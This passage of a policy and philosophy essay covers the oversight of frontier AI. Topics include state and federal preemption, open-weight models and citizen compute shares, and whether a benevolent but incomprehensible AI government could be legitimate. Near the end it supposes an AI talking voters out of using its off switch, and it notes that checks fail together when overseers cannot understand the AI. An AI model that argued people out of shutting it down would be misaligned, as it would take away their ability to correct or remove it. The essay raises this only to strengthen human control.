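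Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord as "police yourselves". In Madison's terms, the accord is a parchment barrier, because it gives nobody outside a company the power to enforce it. It could still serve as a public standard. If a company promises an outside audit and never has one, an employee who knows about the promise can tell a reporter.

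Embedded evaluators would go further. Earlier in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed that outsiders work inside AI companies and examine their systems during development. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators who are present every day can notice things that a visiting auditor would miss, and they would partly replace the human witnesses whom companies lose by automating research. But a company that invites evaluators can ask them to leave, just as Trump dismissed the inspectors general.

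Congress could make the access compulsory. A draft bill from June 2026 would have required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Companies that broke the rules would have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

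The executive branch has its own review, which is voluntary for developers. Newsday (2026) reports that an order Trump signed in June lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The detailed rules are secret, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them. The request seems modest, since Locke thought that rulers should govern by published laws, and the public can't tell whether officials apply a secret rule equally to their friends and critics.

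Allison Stanger, a political scientist, thinks the problem is more basic than testing. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), she argues that AI companies are already writing constitutional rules. The same firm trains a model, owns the computers it runs on, and decides who may use it and how, while citizens have no vote on any of this. She doubts that companies can supervise themselves. Facebook created an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what people could post, but in January 2025 Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting it.

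The word "constitution" is too strong for a product that people can stop using. It fits better when a benefits office or a court relies on the product, because a person with a case there can't go elsewhere. Stanger's most practical remedy is to let users take their accumulated history to another provider, as people keep their phone numbers when they change carriers. That would make it easier to leave a bad company, but it wouldn't give users a say in the rules.

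She also wants local institutions such as public libraries to run their own small AI systems, under rules their boards set. A full national network would cost an estimated $50 to $75 billion over five years. A library that used a big developer's model would still depend on that developer, so the plan works best with models that nobody can withdraw.

### Fifty governments

States can regulate the companies too. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and quickly report serious incidents. California Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI developers and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to bring back a bill that would protect employees who disclose dangers. Keith (2026),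 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes him calling the states "laboratories of democracy".

States offer less protection against the federal government. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court has held that states may not control the federal government's operations, so New York can't forbid the FBI to use a particular AI. But the Court ruled in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government can't conscript state officials. If a president built an AI system to find his opponents, a governor could refuse to let state police help, and the president would then need more federal officers to act on what the system found.

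This arrangement is now contested in a fight over whether federal law should pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act. Under its framework, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but could choose the AI tools their own police use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI* (2026).

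None of this has yet produced a federal statute that overrides state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explained in late November. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president can't cancel state laws by himself. He is right, because the Constitution makes federal laws, but not a president's wishes, supreme over state laws. Pressure can still weaken state laws without a federal statute. Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker one in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it and before any court had ruled.

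The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from placing new requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) says she may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor. Trump could veto the bill.

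Technology companies want one national rulebook. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group, points out that some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the information needed to do so. He also thinks conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. This argument is good for ordinary apps but weaker for the most powerful models. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train with more than 10^26 computing operations. Few small businesses can afford that much computing.

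A federal minimum would give companies some consistency while still letting states act when Washington won't. Courts would have to decide which state laws count as stricter, but that is a smaller problem than leaving one government in charge of every rule.

### A share of the machines

Citizens can already download capable AI. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model, and the developer can't take it back. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The lag may be longer than that, because the average gap in score was 8 points, which would take about seven months to close at the frontier's usual pace. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models for particular tests, which makes the models look better than they are.

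Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. An American who used one to escape her own government's influence might come under some of China's. Jordan Fisher therefore wants developers to publish their training data and methods along with the weights, so people can check for hidden loyalties.

An AI model is of little use without a computer to run it on. Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law lets the state restrict the lawful private use of computers only when it has a compelling reason, such as public safety. The law doesn't provide computers to people who lack them.

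In *Rapid fire governance*, Fisher argues that people have always had roughly equal brains, and that this has helped to keep power balanced. Once machines think better than people, he wants everyone to be guaranteed a fixed share of computing power. People could lend their share for a while, as employees lend their minds to an employer, but they could never sell it, which he likens to selling oneself into slavery.

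The founders' closest equivalent was the militia, whose members would have outnumbered a federal army by at least 17 to one in Madison's estimate. Suppose a country of 340 million people has 10 million AI chips and reserves a fifth of them for citizens. Each of these chips serves 170 people, so each person can use one for about eight and a half minutes a day. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

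| Holder | Chips | Equivalent in citizens' shares |
|---|---:|---:|
| One citizen | 1/170 | 1 |
| An average state government | 10,000 | 1.7 million |
| The federal government | 1 million | 170 million |
| The largest developer | 2 million | 340 million |

If every citizen lent out their whole share of computing power, they would have twice as much as the federal government and the same amount as the largest developer. To give citizens Madison's advantage of 17 to one, the law would have to limit the federal government to about 118,000 chips. A more realistic group, such as a watchdog with 100,000 members, would have fewer than 600 chips.

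Fisher's share would do little to help citizens resist an army, but it would be a good way to keep voters informed, because they don't need to match the government to watch it. If a chip can read 1,000 tokens a second, one person's share covers about 500,000 tokens a day, or several long books. That is plenty for checking what her town council and representative did.

The location of the chips also matters. A militiaman usually kept his musket at home, whereas a citizen keeps a share in a data centre only as long as its operator and the government allow. Stanger describes a laptop chip, due in late 2026, that can run a fairly large model without a data centre. She adds that the chip won't free the user if the seller can still change what the AI may do.

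Fisher accepts that computing power will be scarce as long as energy is scarce, and proposes covering the Moon with solar panels. A government could start with a cheaper measure, such as free access to AI in libraries.

### When one person can do the damage

Madison trusted voters to defeat small factions, but voting won't stop one person who has an AI that can shut down a hospital network.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would let only a small group of testers use the model's full capabilities, Axios reported. In April, Anthropic had similarly offered its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners instead of the public.

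A simple calculation shows why access to a dangerous AI model might be limited to a small group of testers. Suppose one user in ten million would use the model for a devastating attack. With 1,000 testers, the chance that at least one would do so is about 0.01 percent. With 100 million users, about ten probably would. Vetting the testers lowers the risk further, though someone could still steal the model.

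Restricting access creates a different danger, because the few with access can do things that nobody else can detect or counter. A hospital outside the group can't use Astra's full abilities to find security holes in its own network. Exclusive access to powerful AI could also help someone stage a coup. OpenAI itself decided who would be in the group. Stanger accepts that Anthropic's decision in April may have been a responsible one, but objects that one private firm made it without any public process.

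The restriction is also likely to be temporary. If open-weight models reach Astra's hacking ability four to seven months after its release, models that match it will become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. Hacking may not follow the general trend, but companies and governments would be unwise to assume that they have much longer. Restricted access is most useful for giving testers time to repair important systems before everyone else gets the same tools.

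In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine build their case for dispersing AI on the idea that a catastrophe would frighten people into handing control to a few. They argue that those who care about liberty should therefore work hardest to prevent one. They want governments to pay for defences on the scale of the American programme that developed Covid vaccines. AI could rewrite old, insecure software, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders, and cities could test sewage for new diseases. These defences would give governments less reason to restrict AI.

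Spreading AI widely is attractive, but attackers can download a model faster than defenders can repair the weaknesses it helps exploit. A hospital may run old software for years after someone publishes a fix. It is therefore safest to spread abilities that help people read, argue and organise, and most dangerous to spread those that help an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

Others would put the most dangerous AI under central control. A single national project could guard its models better than several competing companies can, and it would have no domestic rival to race against. The United States has kept nuclear weapons under government control since the 1940s without becoming a dictatorship, but a president could not use them to run the country, because they can't replace civil servants or read everyone's messages. Congress and the courts would have to check a project that did AI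 research faster than they could follow, and the president could probably fire the officials in charge.

Drago and Laine warn that such a project would also control most of the economy once AI did most of the work. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's extreme version of central control, in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and AI watches for signs of an attack. Bostrom meant this to illustrate what a society might need if anyone could destroy it, not to propose a policy for today. His example is still a useful warning, because a government that gave everyone dangerous AI might later feel it had to watch everyone.

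A third group would not build superintelligence yet. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in 2025 called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Requiring public support is close to the founders' idea of consent, since superintelligence would change everyone's life and no electorate has voted for it. Supporters of a pause also point out that spreading AI gradually would require slow progress, inspections of data centres and a way to stop violators, so a country capable of this could probably enforce a pause too.

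Someone would have to enforce the pause, and Drago and Laine quote the campaign group PauseAI as conceding that central control could create "a single point of failure". But an agency with power only to forbid dangerous training is less threatening than one that builds and keeps the most powerful AI. Even if it became corrupt, it would have no superintelligence to use against the public. Foreign competition would be a harder problem. Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average, so if the United States stopped alone for a year, it would probably lose its lead.

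## Can people be free under an AI that governs well but cannot be understood?

Open models, state laws and a pause all guard against people who would misuse AI. Suppose instead that nobody misuses it, and an AI governs a country honestly and very competently. Nobody secretly controls it, and people there are richer, safer and more fairly treated than under any human government. But nobody can follow its reasoning, even with full access to its records.

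No such system exists, but imagining one makes it easier to see whether anything would still be wrong once we set aside the usual complaints about error and corruption.

### The case for its rule

The Massachusetts constitution of 1780, which John Adams largely wrote, aimed at "a government of laws and not of men". No government has fully achieved this, because people have to apply the laws. A building inspector can pass his cousin's faulty wiring, and a prosecutor can go easy on a donor's son. This kind of favoritism most harms people who have no friends in the office. An AI has no relatives to favor, and it could give a poor man's permit application the same attention as a property developer's.

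Adams's phrase "a government of laws" comes at the end of a clause that forbids each branch to use the others' powers, because he thought a state got such a government by separating those powers. A single AI that made, applied and judged the law might provide a government of laws without that separation.

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked how anyone could be justified in submitting to another's will. He answered that a legitimate authority provides a service. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) sets out Raz's two conditions for legitimacy. First, by following the authority, people must do better at what they already have reason to do than if they judged for themselves. Second, doing better on that subject must matter more than deciding for oneself.

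Suppose a woman accepts that she should pay a fair share of the cost of hospitals, but would probably miscalculate that share. An honest tax office that calculates it for her helps her do what she already had reason to do. She should pay the bill instead of weighing it against her own estimate, because the office has already considered the same reasons she would. But she should choose her husband herself, even if the office would choose better.

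A citizen doesn't need to understand how her taxes are calculated. If an AI set taxes better than any legislature, it could therefore have a stronger claim to her obedience than the legislature has.

But Raz also required that people be able to know that an authority meets his conditions, because otherwise their belief in it is "haphazard". Placani doubts that people can often know this. Good results may give the woman reason to act as if the AI were legitimate, even if they don't show that it is. She may also not know how much better the results must be to make up for not deciding for herself.

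Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that people in a divided society may have reason to trust different experts. If a devout farmer and a secular doctor each have good grounds for trusting a different adviser, neither adviser gains authority over both people.

### A kindly master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone, though he has the right to whip them whenever he likes. If freedom means only that nobody interferes with you, these slaves are quite free, which seems absurd. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, follows the Romans in holding that a slave is unfree however much his master lets him do. He told Persuasion that the Romans thought having a boss made a person unfree.

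The citizens of the imagined country are in a similar position. Each keeps her house and her job because the AI lets her, and she could do nothing if its policy changed. Pettit's complaint is about the power itself, so the AI's good conduct doesn't answer it.

A defender of such an AI could reply that people governed by it aren't subject to anyone's will. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in *Emile* (1762) that depending on other people harms freedom, but depending on things does not. A farmer who depends on the rain has no master, and an AI that applied published rules might be more like the rain than like a slaveholder.

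This works for an AI that applies an income limit, but not for one that decides what the limit should be, because people would then be subject to its choices and to those of anyone able to retrain it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that decisions without reasons people can understand look arbitrary even when they are correct, and warns of "governance by no one".

Critics also object that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet, because enough of a person's neighbours could always band together to oppress her. But the neighbours would first have to organise, which Madison thought was hard in a large republic, whereas the AI already holds the power and would not need to organise anyone.

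### Why knowing best is not enough

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. He calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude from this that they should rule. Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's skill. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

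Estlund thinks a claim to rule must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, even mistaken ones, but need not be acceptable to people who are crazy or vicious. If being right were enough to justify ruling, and Catholics were right about God, they would be entitled to make everyone else obey, including people who reasonably doubt them.

In the same exchange on Cato Unbound, the economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". That is a good reply to anyone who defends democracy only on the ground that the majority is larger. Estlund instead compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a prisoner merely because he disagrees with the verdict, since trials tend to reach the right verdict and people with very different views can see that they do. Deciding the case by coin flip would be just as fair,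 but the result would not deserve the same respect.

According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Jason Brennan thinks uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. In his view, experts may have no right to rule, but ignorant people have no right to rule others either. Even if he is right, that would justify excluding some voters, not putting the AI in power. Mulligan objects that Estlund's requirement would rule out every plausible form of government, including democracy.

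Estlund's theory might even support the AI's authority. He thinks a system can have authority over people who never agreed to it if refusing to agree would have been wrong. If no reasonable person could deny that an AI governed well, refusing might be wrong. His objection therefore depends on reasonable people continuing to disagree about whether the AI governs well.

They probably would, for a reason the political scientist Robert Dahl gave in a lecture in Chile. In *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl (1985) considers guardianship, Plato's idea that people of superior knowledge and virtue should govern. He treats nuclear weapons as the strongest case for it, because few subjects are as technical or as dangerous. But the hardest questions about nuclear weapons are moral, such as whether a country should destroy enemy cities after losing its own, or when it would be better to surrender. Dahl saw no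 reason to think that weapons experts were better judges of these questions than anyone else, and suspected that their training might dull their moral sense.

In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko attributes three broader claims to Dahl: that ordinary people are as competent as any elite on moral questions, that an uncontrolled elite won't act on moral truths even if it knows them, and that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko rejects all three because he thinks some people inevitably have more of the virtues that governing requires.

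Dahl's first two claims might not apply to a benevolent superintelligence, but the third would. If three such systems disagreed about when to surrender, someone would have to choose between them, and would need the moral judgement the guardians were supposed to supply.

### Consent that people can take back

The Declaration of Independence justified withdrawing consent from the king by listing more than twenty complaints against him. Like Locke, its signers assumed that ordinary people could recognise abuse. People could not draw up such a list against a ruler whose harmful decisions looked just like its wise ones.

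*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate authority depends on conditional authorisation, such as an election that a ruler might lose. If people regard a system as superintelligent, nobody seems qualified to resist its judgement, and the authorisation becomes unconditional.

Jefferson thought a right to repeal laws was too weak. In a 1789 letter to Madison, he proposed that every constitution and law expire after 19 years, when about half the adults who had agreed to it would be dead, so that each generation could consent for itself. Madison replied that this would weaken respect for government, and that people who leave a law in force tacitly accept it. Madison was probably right about ordinary laws, but Jefferson's idea is better for an AI government, because silence is poor evidence of consent when people can't judge what they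 are consenting to. However, making people vote when a law expires doesn't help them decide how to vote.

They would also need an alternative to AI rule. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Seth Lazar argues that consent has moral force only if people have a reasonable alternative to giving it. He was writing about digital platforms, but his point applies even more to governments. After forty years of AI rule, a country might have no tax officials or engineers who could take over, so its people would have to vote for the AI to keep basic services running.

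### Six tests

Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) combines many of these objections into six tests. Rost applies each test first to an existing institution and then to an AI that is far more capable than any human institution but has a limited task, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. The AI sincerely tries to do its job, people may override or dissolve it, and its mandate needs regular renewal.

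| Test | Existing example | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can it justify its power to citizens? | COMPAS in criminal sentencing | Structural failure, needs new theory |
| Accountability: must it explain itself and face penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
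| Non-domination: can people effectively contest its power? | European Commission | Structural failure, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Structural failure, design might fix it |
| Resilience: can government survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure, design might fix it |

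Existing institutions pass this test only imperfectly. Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use COMPAS risk scores to inform a sentence but not to determine it. Roman dictators held power for at most six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC, but modern emergency powers have tended to last. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed EU law on collective action, and the Commission withdrew it. The Commission said it did so because the law lacked support among governments, not because it accepted the objections.

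Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist no matter how engineers built the system. He thinks better design might fix two of the four failures. Several AIs could check one another, so that the government didn't depend on any single one, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the AI's mandate. Those limits would be under constant pressure, because a legislature that saw the AI do one job well would have good reason to give it another.

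He thinks the failures of legitimacy and non-domination need new theory. Researchers may learn to read an AI's reasoning if it is hidden, but that won't help if the reasoning is beyond human understanding. Reformers usually deal with domination by replacing officials or narrowing their powers, but neither would close the gap in ability between the AI and the people overseeing it.

One could object that Rost took his tests from democratic theory and so was bound to reject rule by a machine. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for human institutions. This is only partly convincing, because the AI's failure on the tests of legitimacy and non-domination follows almost directly from defining it as something people can't understand or contest. His conclusion is conditional, and he accepts that legitimacy would become a technical problem if the AI's reasoning turned out to be hidden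 rather than incomprehensible.

### Why the checks fail together

A central bank that explains itself badly must still answer questions from legislators, who can also help replace its leaders, so the other checks still work when one is weak. Rost argues that a superintelligent AI would be different, because legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all require people who can evaluate it independently. Human overseers would share a blind spot, as AI auditors can, because none of them could evaluate the AI this way.

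Suppose there are three checks. Each catches 90 percent of the abuses that overseers can understand and none of those they can't, and the checks are otherwise independent. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

| Abuses that overseers can understand | Missed by any one check | Missed by all three |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 28% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 55% | about 50% |

Ten more checks would not bring the second row below 20 percent. Anything that helped people understand more of what the AI did would.

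### A difference of degree or of kind?

People already obey institutions they don't understand. Most Americans couldn't explain how the Federal Reserve chooses an interest rate, or why a court dismissed a case for lack of standing, yet they don't feel enslaved.

But other people do understand these institutions. University economists criticise the Federal Reserve, members of its own committee dissent in public, and a senator's staff can explain the dispute to the senator. An ordinary citizen relies on this chain of people, and she could join it if she studied economics. The chain can gradually get longer and weaker, but the situation is different in kind when nobody independent of the ruler can evaluate its reasons, because citizens then have no independent, informed judgement to rely on.

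AI might not reach that point as often as Rost expects, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished one. If an AI designed a bus timetable that got everyone to work sooner for the same money, passengers would soon know. It would be harder to check whether a new inheritance law would make the country better in fifty years.

### An AI central bank and an AI legislature

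If Congress let an AI set interest rates, told it to keep inflation near 2 percent, and left the price statistics to a separate agency, people could see the AI's results even though they could not follow its reasoning. Raz's kind of legitimacy is therefore possible.

Confirming that an AI governs better than people would take a long time. Suppose a human committee keeps inflation close to the target in 60 percent of years and the AI would do so in 80 percent. With a 5 percent risk of a false positive, a test would need about 33 years of annual results to have an 80 percent chance of confirming the improvement. Very bad performance, such as 10 percent inflation, would show much sooner.

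The AI bank does fairly well on the other tests. It could ruin businesses but couldn't jail anyone. Congress could give the job back to people, as long as some economists stayed in practice, and interest rates could stay where they were during the handover. Its mandate would be harder to limit, because the AI might show that it could control inflation better if it also set taxes.

Even this narrow job involves moral choices. In the early 1980s Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate to about 20 percent. Inflation fell from over 14 percent to under 4, while unemployment reached 10.8 percent. Farmers drove tractors to the Fed's headquarters in protest, and Volcker had to defend the policy before Congress. If Congress told an AI only to return inflation to 2 percent, the AI would decide how fast to do it and how much unemployment to accept along the way.

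An AI legislature would have no preset goal to be judged against, because its job would be to choose the country's goals. To judge whether it had succeeded, people would first have to settle the questions they now settle by voting. Rost describes a regress in which overseers need a measure of good government, but judging whether that measure captures what people value may take the abilities they lack.

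An AI legislature also does worse on the remaining tests. It could make anything a crime and could rewrite the rules for its own removal, unless a constitution stopped it and someone else interpreted that constitution. It would decide what every other public body may do, so its scope would have no natural limit. A mistake in its values could affect every new law.

An AI could instead draft bills for elected legislators to debate, much as COMPAS informs judges in Wisconsin. The AI would then be advising the legislators rather than ruling, as long as they sometimes rejected its drafts for reasons of their own.

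### A power to dismiss

Suppose citizens could dismiss the AI at any time by majority vote, and the off switch worked without its cooperation. The AI would then govern only as long as citizens let it, just as a master whom his slave could dismiss would keep his position only as long as the slave allowed. That seems to remove a good part of the domination, even if citizens made poor decisions about when to dismiss the AI.

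An off switch would not give people control of an AI they cannot understand. A passenger who can stop a taxi in a strange city isn't a prisoner, but she isn't choosing the route if she can't tell a shortcut from a detour. She may stop a good driver or stay with a bad one. The AI could also talk voters out of using the switch, since AI systems already out-argue champion debaters.

Citizens could still see whether the AI had become a tyranny by Madison's definition, cancelled an election or stopped publishing its records, even if they could not understand its reasons. A constitution could require people to switch the AI off if it did any of these things. This would catch crude abuses, but not an AI that followed every rule while slowly changing the country in ways its people would not have chosen.

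A country could also return parts of the government to human officials for one year in every ten. One such year would prove little about who governed better, but several would give citizens the comparison that Raz's test requires. These years would also keep some officials in practice, so that people had the alternative that Lazar thinks consent requires. They would probably also bring slower courts and more corruption. If voters refused to accept this, the country would eventually lose the people it needed to govern itself and could no longer safely dismiss the AI.
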